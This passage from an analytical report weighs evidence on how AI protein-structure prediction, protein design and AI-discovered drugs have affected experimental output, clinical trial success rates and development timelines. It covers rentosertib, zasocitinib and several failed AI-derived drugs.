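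Part of the conflict is only apparent. Hill and Stein counted papers about what proteins do, and a biologist who has a good prediction may no longer need a first experimental structure. So biologists could be studying a wider range of proteins without determining the structures of a wider range by experiment. The disagreement between Mohnen and Gans and Sun and colleagues is harder to resolve. Sun and colleagues assume that the old decline would have continued, which it might not have. Mohnen and Gans avoid that assumption by comparing proteins with one another, but the proteins that AlphaFold predicts well differ in other ways from those it predicts badly, and statistical controls may not remove every difference. The disagreement matters because future models will be trained on the structures that experiments produce now. If Mohnen and Gans are right, the training data will include more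 structures but fewer unfamiliar ones.

### Papers, patents and clinical citations

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, followed the users of AlphaFold 2 rather than the proteins. Their employer, the Innovation Growth Lab, received support from Google DeepMind for the study but kept control of the methods. They matched researchers and laboratories on such things as publication history, discipline and location, and compared those who built on AlphaFold 2 with other structural biologists. The users submitted 45 to 49 per cent more experimental structures. The other differences were these:

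| Outcome | Papers | Individual researchers | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of publications | Not applicable | +2.5% | +5.1% |
| Citations by other papers | +28.9% | +8.1% | +10.4% |
| Citations in patents | +36.8% | +22.6% | +34.2% |
| Citations in clinical articles | Roughly doubled | No significant change | No significant change |

Google DeepMind (2025) cites the doubling as a sign of AlphaFold's impact, but the numbers are small, with only 267 clinical articles citing papers that built directly on AlphaFold 2. Researchers and laboratories showed no significant change, so it is also doubtful that adopting the tool moved anyone's work closer to patients. When Ampudia Vicente and Richardson further compared AlphaFold's adopters with people who had adopted other new methods in structural biology, AlphaFold's advantage in patents mostly disappeared. Their colleagues conclude in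 Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* that AlphaFold had a "moderate and mixed impact" on applied work.

Better laboratories may also adopt new tools sooner, in which case some of these differences would have appeared without AlphaFold. The 45 per cent rise in structures can be reconciled with Hill and Stein's level total. Sun and colleagues found that 20.5 per cent of the structures deposited in 2024 belonged to papers citing AlphaFold 2. If those scientists would otherwise have produced 14.1 structures for every 20.5 they deposited (20.5 divided by 1.45), AlphaFold added only 6.4 structures in every hundred, which would be easy to miss in the total.

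There is some evidence about who benefited. Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025), in *AI-qualizing Science*, found that researchers at lower-ranked universities gained a larger share of the protein papers in top journals. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) reports that cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen proteins, changed how the whole field worked, whereas AlphaFold's early impact was mostly on computational researchers.

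### Designing new proteins

Protein design is the making of proteins that do not occur in nature. It reverses the folding problem, because the designer starts with a job, such as sticking to a virus, and looks for a sequence that will do it. David Baker of the University of Washington received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the other half.

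A typical project begins with the backbone, the path of the chain without its side groups. RFdiffusion, a program from Baker's laboratory, learned to generate backbones by removing random noise that had been added to known structures. Given pure noise and a target, it produces a new backbone that fits against the target. A different network then selects amino acids that should fold into that backbone. Designers usually run the sequence through AlphaFold or a similar model and discard it if the predicted shape differs from the intended one. Finally, they order DNA for the remaining sequences, have bacteria or yeast make the proteins, and test them.

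Success rates have risen most for binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. *Design of protein-binding proteins from the target structure alone* (Longxing Cao and colleagues, 2022) had to test between 15,000 and 100,000 designs for each target, and far fewer than 1 per cent worked. *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (Joseph Watson and colleagues, 2023) introduced RFdiffusion and tested 95 designs for each of five targets, with a success rate of 19 per cent. *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (Martin Pacesa and colleagues, 2025) reported success rates of 10 to 100 per cent depending on the target, with an average of about 46 per cent. The three teams used different targets and tests, so their rates can't be compared exactly, but needing to test only a few dozen designs instead of tens of thousands makes the method practical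 for an ordinary laboratory.

Antibodies are harder to design because they bind their targets with flexible loops. In *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion* (2025), Nathaniel Bennett and colleagues screened about 9,000 designs for some targets to find a handful that bound. *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025), from the company Chai Discovery, reported a 16 per cent success rate with at most 20 designs for each of 52 targets. The company found at least one binder for half of the targets.

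An enzyme must speed up a chemical reaction as well as bind to a molecule. Andy Hsien-Wei Yeh and colleagues (2023), in *De novo design of luciferases using deep learning*, made enzymes that produce light. Three of their 7,648 designs for the first target molecule worked. For a second, similar molecule, two of 46 worked, which raised the success rate from 0.04 to 4 per cent. Anna Lauko and colleagues (2025), in *Computational design of serine hydrolases*, designed enzymes about as efficient as a typical natural one, though they measured this on a test molecule that is unusually easy to split.

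The designed protein that has advanced furthest in human use is SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine that carries pieces of the virus on a ball-shaped particle designed at Baker's institute. South Korea approved it in June 2022 after a Phase 3 trial. Its designers used software based mainly on physics, before current AI methods existed. Among proteins developed with more help from AI, one of the most advanced is GB-0895, an asthma antibody from the company Generate:Biomedicines, which entered Phase 3 trials in late 2025. Generate used AI to improve an existing antibody, which is a smaller step than inventing one. No protein that AI designed from scratch had reached Phase 3 by then.

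### The disputed CRISPR-like enzymes

AI can also look for useful proteins that evolution has already made. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of its Claude model, working in parallel as agents, had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. According to Hunt (2026), in CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the clue was an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

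Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Anthropic's reported discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that the team had been sharing that work with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

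If Anthropic is right, two groups reached the same result independently. That makes the pattern more likely to be real, but the Copenhagen team can claim to have seen it first. If Mestre is right, the result is just as real but is weaker evidence that AI can make discoveries alone. Either way, working out what the system does could take much longer than finding it, as happened with CRISPR.

### What the models still predict poorly

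The folding problem is nearly solved for single, compact proteins. In the 2024 round of CASP, at least one team correctly predicted the overall fold of every target, according to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*. The teams still had trouble with proteins that change shape when another chain attaches.

Motion is a more general weakness, because many proteins work by switching between shapes, as haemoglobin does when it picks up oxygen. ISTA's *Toward Experiment-Guided AlphaFold* (2026) explains that AlphaFold tends to reduce such a protein to one dominant shape and overlook the conditions around it, and describes a way to correct this using experimental data. Hill and Stein cite a comparison with about 100 experimental structures, in which roughly 10 per cent of even the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of position. Such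 an error in the pocket where a drug should fit could ruin a design.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts the structures that proteins form with drugs and DNA. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* reports that several freely available models now beat it. But knowing where a molecule binds is not enough to determine how tightly it binds. *Boltz-2*, by Saro Passaro and colleagues (2025), describes a model that predicts this. On public tests, the model came close to the accuracy of slow physical simulations with a small fraction of the computation. Its predictions correlated reasonably well with the results in only three of eight sets of unpublished measurements from a drug company.

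A protein's effects in a living body are the hardest to predict. A protein that binds its target well in a test tube may provoke an immune reaction, leave through the kidneys within minutes, or attach to the same target in healthy tissue. Doctors have tried very few designed proteins in people, so there is little data for training a model.

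## Do drugs found with AI do better in human trials?

Most promising drugs fail when companies test them in people, so human trials are the best check on whether AI's advances in the laboratory will help patients. Drugs found with AI seem to get through the earliest trials more often than other drugs. Too few have finished later trials to show whether they are also more likely to work. By late 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed.

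### The phases of a trial and how many drugs pass them

After testing a drug in cells and animals, a company usually has to test it in people in three phases and then ask a regulator for approval. The group sizes below are the FDA's, as summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The pass rates come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), which analysed 10,954 programmes, each pairing one drug with one disease.

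| Stage | People tested | Main question | Share that passed, 2014–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Is the drug safe, and at what dose? | 47.3% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | 28.0% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative, and is it safe in large groups? | 55.0% |
| Regulator's review | None | Does the evidence justify approval? | 91.8% |

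Multiplying the four rates gives 0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 0.067, so about one drug in 15 that enters Phase 1 reaches the market. The odds are 17.0 per cent for skin diseases, 5.3 per cent for neurological diseases, 4.7 per cent for cancer and 4.5 per cent for lung diseases.

"Passing" a phase means only that the company took the drug to the next stage. Companies also drop drugs that work but would not sell. Phase 1 pass rates fell from over 75 per cent in 2006–08 to under 40 per cent in 2021–23. Chancellor's explanation is that companies used to treat Phase 1 as a safety check on healthy volunteers, but now often enrol patients, look for early signs of benefit and stop the weaker drugs before paying for a larger trial. A high Phase 1 pass rate can therefore mean that a company has good drugs or that it is reluctant to drop bad ones.

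### What counts as an AI-discovered drug

A drug is called AI-discovered if researchers used AI for much of the work of finding its target, designing its molecule, or both. The target is what the drug acts on in the body, usually a protein. To choose one, researchers have to predict from biology whether blocking that protein will help the patient. Designing a molecule that blocks it is a chemistry problem. There is no agreed threshold for how much of this work AI must do for a drug to count as AI-discovered.

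Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, shows how much the threshold matters. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that relays signals in the immune system. AI did not find this target. Bristol Myers Squibb was already testing another TYK2 drug, deucravacitinib, when Nimbus Therapeutics identified zasocitinib in 2020. Nimbus worked with Schrödinger, whose software simulates the forces between a candidate molecule and an enzyme to calculate how tightly they will bind. Such simulations are slow, so chemists commonly run them on some molecules and train a machine-learning model on the results to estimate the rest. Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds with this mixture of physics and machine learning.

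In Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, Graham Heap, programme head at Takeda, the Japanese company that bought the drug, credits "AI assisted design" with greatly increasing the number of compounds the chemists could screen. But Peter Tummino, head of research at Nimbus, said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use", according to AIAIAI.FYI. Keiper (2023), then the chief executive of Nimbus, described the company's founding idea as putting computational chemistry in charge of inventing molecules. Tummino's caution seems right, because the simulations apply known physics and computers could run them, more slowly, long before the current wave of AI.

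By a loose enough definition, the FDA has already approved an AI-discovered treatment. Early in 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI used its software to search for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19 and picked out baricitinib, an arthritis pill. Large trials later confirmed the benefit, and the FDA approved the new use in 2022. If the definition requires AI to have both found the target and designed the molecule, the drug that has advanced furthest is rentosertib, which entered Phase 3 in September 2026.

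### Counting the successes

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, made the first systematic count. In the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI, they identified 75 drugs and vaccines that had entered human trials since 2015. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, their definition covered new molecules, old drugs with new uses, and drugs aimed at targets that AI had found. By the end of 2023, 24 of the 75 had finished Phase 1 and 21 of those had succeeded, a rate of 87.5 per cent. Ten had finished Phase 2, and four of those had succeeded.

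Jayatunga and colleagues concluded that AI is very good at producing molecules with the properties a drug needs, but that these molecules succeeded in Phase 2 at about the historical average rate. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives the usual explanation. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, including whether it is toxic and how long it stays in the body. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and even a well-designed molecule will not help them if it acts on the wrong target.

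This explanation is plausible, but four successes among ten drugs are too few to support it. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval, meaning the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from 12 to 74 per cent, which includes both half and double the industry's Phase 2 rate of 28 per cent. Even if AI made no difference, ten drugs with a 28 per cent chance each would produce four or more successes about 30 per cent of the time. Researchers would need roughly 115 finished Phase 2 programmes to have a four-in-five chance of telling a true rate of 40 per cent from one of 28 per cent.

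The Phase 1 result is harder to put down to luck. The interval for 21 out of 24 runs from 68 to 97 per cent, while historical averages lie between 40 and 65 per cent. But AI may not be the cause of the difference:

- AI companies may choose easier problems. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where unpleasant surprises in Phase 1 are less likely.
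- A start-up with one drug and impatient investors has more reason than a large company to press on after a mediocre Phase 1 trial.
- Chancellor counts each disease separately, so a drug that succeeds in one disease and fails in four others adds four failures to the industry's record. Jayatunga and colleagues counted molecules.

The mix of diseases probably makes AI's success rate look worse, because about half of the AI drugs' trials were in cancer, where most drugs fail. A comparison disease by disease might favour AI more. *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development* adds that several of the Phase 2 failures were due to business or operational decisions. Excluding these would raise AI's success rate, but the industry's rate includes such failures too.

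In a newer count, *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) deals with the problem of start-ups by comparing programmes at small drug companies that verifiably used AI with programmes at similar companies that did not. Over the latest three years, 75 per cent of the AI programmes passed Phase 1, a substantially higher share than in the other group. In Phase 2 the two groups did about equally well, and too few programmes had finished Phase 3 to analyse.

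Roland points out that if AI companies were simply pushing weak drugs into Phase 2, more of their drugs would fail there. They do not seem to, which is the best evidence so far that the Phase 1 advantage is real, though it is limited. Roland calls the group of programmes relatively small without giving its size, and most of them used AI to design a molecule for a known target, so Bender's objection still applies. Success rates for the industry as a whole did not change.

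### What the rates would mean for new medicines

If AI drugs kept their 2024 success rates and did as well as other drugs in Phase 3 and regulatory review, their chance of reaching the market would be 17.7 per cent instead of 6.7 per cent. The table changes one phase at a time.

| Assumption | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Review | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry rates | 47.3% | 28.0% | 55.0% | 91.8% | 6.7% |
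| AI rate in Phase 1 only | 87.5% | 28.0% | 55.0% | 91.8% | 12.4% |
| AI rate in Phase 2 only | 47.3% | 40.0% | 55.0% | 91.8% | 9.6% |
| AI rates in both | 87.5% | 40.0% | 55.0% | 91.8% | 17.7% |

BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports a similar projection by the investment-data firm PitchBook, of a rise in overall success from about 8 to 18 per cent. PitchBook saw an improvement in Phase 2 because it compared AI's 40 per cent success rate with a current industry average of 29 per cent, while Jayatunga and colleagues compared it with older averages and saw none. Neither comparison deserves much confidence, since the 40 per cent figure is based on only ten drugs. If the Phase 2 rate were at the bottom of its confidence interval, overall success would be about 5 per cent, slightly worse than the industry's, and if it were at the top,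 overall success would be 33 per cent.

Most of the gain in the table comes from Phase 1, because AI's measured advantage is largest there. But Phase 2 has the most room for improvement. If every drug passed Phase 2 and nothing else changed, overall success would rise to 23.9 per cent, compared with 14.1 per cent if every drug passed Phase 1 and 12.2 per cent if every drug passed Phase 3.

The multiplication also assumes that the extra drugs passing Phase 1 are as likely to work as the rest, but they may be harmless and ineffective. If all of them failed in Phase 2, the Phase 2 pass rate would drop to 15 per cent and overall success would stay at 6.7 per cent. Jayatunga's ten drugs are too few to rule out a rate of 15 per cent, though Roland's comparison makes it less likely.

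At a success rate of 17.7 per cent, the same number of drugs entering trials would yield 2.6 times as many new medicines. That would be a large improvement for an industry whose success rate has been falling, though well short of the tenfold speed-up that Amodei expects. To reach tenfold, AI would also have to supply many more good candidates or shorten the trials.

### Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring

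Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis gradually fills the lungs with scar tissue and usually kills patients within a few years. The drugs that doctors have long used slow the disease but do not stop it. Insilico Medicine used AI to look for a new drug target and chose TNIK, an enzyme that helps switch on the cells that produce scar tissue. According to AIAIAI.FYI, one of the trial's lead investigators says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before.

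Insilico then used generative AI to propose molecules that would fit into a pocket of the enzyme. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate ready for final laboratory and animal tests. A Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people found the drug, now called rentosertib, safe enough to continue testing.

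The Phase 2a trial, which Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the design. Doctors randomly assigned patients to a placebo or one of three doses (30 milligrams once a day, 30 twice a day or 60 once a day) for 12 weeks, on top of their usual treatment. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects included liver damage, diarrhoea and low potassium.

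The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo. The increase is striking because patients with this disease normally lose capacity.

But each group had only about 18 patients. Xu and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the highest dose and −116.1 to 75.6 for placebo. Calculated roughly from these intervals, the difference between the groups could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 250 millilitres. The result is encouraging, but chance could still explain it. IntuitionLabs, a software company that follows the field, quotes Xu and colleagues as warning that AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase 2 about as often as others.

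Promising early results for a lung fibrosis drug have failed to hold up in larger trials before. Ziritaxestat, which was developed without AI, also appeared to preserve lung capacity in a 12-week trial with 23 patients. Two Phase 3 trials then enrolled 1,306 patients, but the companies stopped both early because the drug was not slowing the disease and its benefits no longer justified its risks (Toby Maher and colleagues, 2023).

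Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial treated its first patient in September 2026. It will compare the drug with placebo in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, for a year each. If the trial has two equal groups, each will be about nine times as large as those in the earlier trial, which should make the estimate of the drug's effect roughly three times as precise. The main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry. They will matter more for judging AI than any other expected result, because AI chose both the target and the molecule, in the field of medicine with the lowest success rate.

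### Zasocitinib, a drug for psoriasis

Zasocitinib is closer to approval. In its Phase 2 trial, 259 patients received one of four doses or a placebo. After 12 weeks, about two-thirds of those on the two highest doses had improved by at least 75 per cent on the standard severity score, compared with 6 per cent on placebo, according to *New and Emerging Oral/Topical Small-Molecule Treatments for Psoriasis*.

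Takeda then ran two Phase 3 trials, with 693 and 1,108 adults, comparing the drug with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill. PharmaShots' *Takeda Presents P-III (LATITUDE) Studies Data on Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis* gives the share of patients whose skin was clear or almost clear after 16 weeks:

| Trial | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 693 patients | 71.4% | 32.1% | 10.7% |
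| 1,108 patients | 69.2% | 29.7% | 12.6% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Side effects were more common on the drug than on placebo. Over the 16 weeks, 62.1 per cent of patients on the drug reported some medical problem, against 46.9 per cent on placebo, according to ChemXplore's *Takeda’s Zasocitinib*. Common problems included colds, other infections of the nose and throat, and acne.

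Another Phase 3 trial compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib, an earlier drug that also targets TYK2. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reports that 36.5 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9 per cent on deucravacitinib. Heap had predicted an advantage from laboratory work in which Takeda's researchers added the drugs to blood from healthy volunteers and modelled the doses that patients take. They estimated that zasocitinib would block 91 per cent of TYK2's activity over a day, and deucravacitinib 24 per cent.

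This complicates the idea that good chemistry helps in Phase 1 and good biology helps in Phase 2. The two drugs share a target, so the difference in benefit must come largely from the molecules. When biologists already know that a target matters, a better molecule can make a treatment much more effective.

The FDA is due to decide whether to approve Takeda's psoriasis drug in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), and Europe's regulator is also reviewing it. Many headlines will probably call an approval the first for an AI drug. An approval would be good evidence that computers can help chemists improve on an existing medicine, but very little evidence about whether AI can find new ways to treat disease, because the target was already known and drugs for skin diseases have one of the highest success rates in medicine.

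### Drugs that failed

Verge Genomics used AI to study tissue from people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The analysis identified an enzyme called PIKfyve as a target, and the company developed VRG50635 to block it. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that the drug did not get past an early-stage trial. Like rentosertib, VRG50635 tested a target picked by AI, but its failure counts as evidence against AI's ability to pick good targets. That evidence is limited, however, because almost every ALS drug has failed, regardless of how its target was chosen.

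Recursion, another AI company, photographs huge numbers of diseased cells and uses machine learning to spot compounds that make them look healthy again. It found REC-994 this way, as a possible treatment for cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain. The company gave 62 patients one of two doses or a placebo for a year. The drug was safe, and in early brain scans the clusters appeared to shrink at the higher dose. Longer follow-up did not confirm this effect, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. *AI in Drug Discovery* attributes the decision to limited efficacy.

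BenevolentAI had a similar result in 2023 with BEN-2293, an ointment for eczema. In a Phase 2a trial, patients tolerated it well, but it relieved their itching and inflammation no better than a placebo.

Companies dropped other drugs before anyone could learn whether they worked. Exscientia and Sumitomo designed DSP-1181 for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and in 2020 the press widely described it as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that the companies abandoned it after Phase 1, although it appeared safe. Exscientia also gave up a cancer drug when a competitor's results suggested that drugs of that type had little effect. That decision was probably sensible, and it shows that designing a molecule quickly is of limited use when the approach itself is in doubt.

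The most serious failure was Schrödinger's leukaemia drug SGR-2921, which the company halted in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths. Schrödinger had also helped to design zasocitinib with much the same software, so anyone who counts zasocitinib as a success for AI should count SGR-2921 as a failure. Companies and journalists are more likely to describe a drug as found with AI if it succeeds, so a count that relies on their descriptions will make AI look better than it is.

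## How much faster could new treatments reach patients?

A new drug usually takes 12 to 15 years to go from early research to approval, and human trials take up most of that time. So far, AI has mainly sped up the work before the trials. Even if that work went ten times faster, each drug would reach patients only about one and a half times as fast. Larger gains would require shorter trials or many more drugs going through them at once.

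### How long each stage takes

In *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), Steven Paul and colleagues estimated how long each stage of drug development takes once researchers have chosen a target. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives more recent figures for the stages that involve patients and regulators.

| Stage | Paul and colleagues, 2010 | Data from 2011–20 |
|---|---|---|
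| Discovery, from a target to a candidate drug | 4.5 years | Not covered |
| Safety tests in the laboratory and in animals | 1.0 | Not covered |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Regulator's review | 1.5 | 1.3 |

In the 2010 estimates, a drug takes 12 years to reach the end of Phase 3 and 13.5 years to reach the market. Neither figure includes the research that first linked the drug's target to a disease, which can take decades.

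Trials have not become quicker. According to IQVIA (2026), a health-data company, the median drug spent 10 years in clinical development in 2025. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) gives 8.9 years for 2024. Much of this time is spent waiting. IQVIA (2025) found that enrolling patients took 15.9 months and that gaps between trials added 17 months to a typical programme. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps then grew by three months.

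Instant decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would typically bring new treatments to patients less than a year sooner. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that the FDA's median review time fell from 26.6 months before late 1992 to 9.9 months in the decade up to 2022.

### What faster discovery does to the total

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl worked out how much a whole task gains when only part of it speeds up. If that part takes up a share f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole task becomes faster by a factor of

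S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Discovery takes 4.5 of the 12 years up to the end of Phase 3, so its share of the time, f, is 0.375. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the overall speedup, S, is 1 / (0.625 + 0.0375), or about 1.5. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

| Change | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 years | 1.0 |
| Discovery 3 times as fast | 9.0 | 1.3 |
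| Discovery 10 times as fast | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| Discovery takes no time at all | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Trials twice as fast | 8.8 | 1.4 |
| Discovery 10 times and trials twice as fast | 4.7 | 2.6 |

If trials and review take as long as they did in 2011–20, the full path takes 16 years, and making discovery ten times faster makes the whole path only 1.3 times faster. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to AI in chip design, cautions that the stages of real projects do not run strictly one after another and that AI may speed up several at once. Drug companies can also overlap some stages, but they must discover a molecule before they can test it in a trial.

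A tenfold speed-up in discovery is optimistic for now. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues reviewed published cases in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) and concluded that current AI could make biomedical research about twice as fast. They thought future AI might make laboratory work up to 25 times faster and mental work up to 100 times faster, but the eight senior researchers they consulted doubted that AI could greatly speed up designing and running experiments. Rentosertib, the drug for lung scarring, took 18 months to get from target to candidate, while Hebenstreit and colleagues put the usual time at five to six years or more. That is more than three times as fast, but it is a single favourable case. Roland found no sign yet that AI has shortened development across the industry.

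### More drugs at once

Amodei's tenfold speed-up relies largely on running many projects in parallel rather than finishing each one in a tenth of the time. This idea is known as Gustafson's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) describes as using extra capacity to solve more problems in the same time.

Amodei's forecast still depends on how long each drug takes. He assumes that researchers will need a few tries at each problem and that each try will take about a year. If a try takes eight years, researchers can test one generation of drugs in the decade he allows, but they won't have time to test a second that uses what they learned from the first one's failures.

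In the past, new medicines have not increased as fast as drug candidates. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* reports that the number of drugs in development roughly quadrupled, from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025. The FDA's yearly approvals of new drugs only about doubled. The number in development then fell by 3.9 per cent, partly because the data firm Citeline changed how it counts. Every extra trial also needs patients, doctors and money. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) cites an industry survey suggesting that the number of programmes could grow by more than 10 per cent in three to five years.

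### Eroom's law

Drug researchers have made their tools far more powerful before. In the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold, and DNA sequencing has become over a billion times faster since the 1970s. Yet *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that the cost of R&D per approved drug doubled roughly every nine years between 1950 and 2010, an increase of nearly a hundredfold after inflation. This trend is called Eroom's law, which reverses the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law, the rule that computer chips steadily improve.

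The trend seems to have stopped around 2010. Deloitte estimates that drug companies' return on research recovered from 4.3 per cent in 2023 to 7.0 per cent in 2025. But it attributes the recovery to a few obesity, diabetes and Alzheimer's drugs with very high expected sales, so this is weak evidence that companies have become better at finding drugs.

Scannell and Bosley think the tests researchers use to choose drugs are a large part of the problem. A compound that cures a mouse may do nothing for a person. They define a test's predictive validity as the correlation between drug candidates' scores on it and how well they do in people. A correlation of 0 means the test is useless, and 1 means it ranks the candidates perfectly.

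A simplified version of their model shows why this matters so much. Suppose test scores and performance in people both follow a bell curve, and a company picks the compound with the best test score. The table gives that compound's expected performance in people, in standard deviations above the average compound.

| Compounds tested | Validity 0.4 | Validity 0.5 | Validity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
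| 10,000 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 100,000 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 2.63 |

Raising validity from 0.5 to 0.6 helps as much as testing ten times as many compounds. In Scannell and Bosley's full model, where successes are very rare, a change of 0.1 could offset a tenfold or even a hundredfold change in the number of compounds tested. They suspect average validity has fallen because good tests lead to good drugs, and researchers then move on to diseases without good tests.

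If they are right, AI will add little by proposing more molecules but could add a great deal by better predicting results in humans. Amodei hopes such predictions will come from improved animal and cell models or from simulations. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, a 2026 reply to him, Teslo objects that AI would have to learn to make these predictions from human data, which come from trials, so slow trials would delay progress in the AI as well as the drugs.

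### Do better drugs need shorter trials?

Amodei blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need a large trial to tell whether it is worth taking. He expects AI to produce drugs with much larger effects, which would need smaller trials and get approved sooner.

The statistics support him on size. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drug's effect by the usual standard, a trial needs roughly

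n = 16 / d²

patients in each of two groups, where d is the difference between the groups' average results divided by the standard deviation among patients. A small effect of 0.2 requires 400 patients per group, 0.4 requires 100, and 0.8 requires 25. Doubling the effect cuts the number to a quarter, so at a steady rate of recruitment, 16 months of enrolment would become four.

But trials also have to show that a drug is safe, and a large benefit does not make rare side effects easier to find. Researchers need to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. Under international guidelines from 1994, about 1,500 people should have taken a drug meant for years of use, at least 100 of them for a year.

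The psoriasis pill zasocitinib beat placebo by so much that about a dozen patients per group would have been enough to detect the effect, but Takeda enrolled 693 people in one Phase 3 trial to study safety and compare the pill with an older one. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March 2027, about seven years will have passed since Nimbus identified the molecule.

The FDA's breakthrough designation already speeds up the development of drugs that look much better than existing ones in early trials. According to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, these drugs finish development about 1.3 years sooner. Drugs with accelerated approval, which can rely on early signs of benefit, finish about three years sooner. Even with these savings, the process takes far longer than a year.

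### The Covid vaccines

Amodei's best example is the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19, which were approved in nine months. He thinks two months would have been possible. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* reports a median development time of 7.3 years for infectious disease medicines registered in Europe, compared with eight months for the two fastest Covid vaccines.

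The Covid-19 vaccines worked extremely well. In Pfizer and BioNTech's trial, Fernando Polack and colleagues (2020) recorded 162 cases of the disease in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. The trial still needed about 43,000 people, because fewer than 1 per cent of those on placebo fell ill during it. It finished quickly because the virus was spreading fast and symptoms appear within days of infection.

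Companies also overlapped trial phases, governments paid for factories before the results were in, and regulators examined data as they arrived. The vaccines show that a trial system can move much faster when everyone makes one disease the priority, but they are weaker evidence that it could do so for hundreds of diseases at once.

### Ageing and other slow diseases

Teslo argues that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed, and evidence from osteoporosis supports the distinction. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone much as women do after menopause, so tests on them predict unusually well which drugs will work. In Phase 3, osteoporosis drugs succeed 83.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 57.8 per cent for drugs in general. But fractures are rare, so a Phase 3 trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million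 to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

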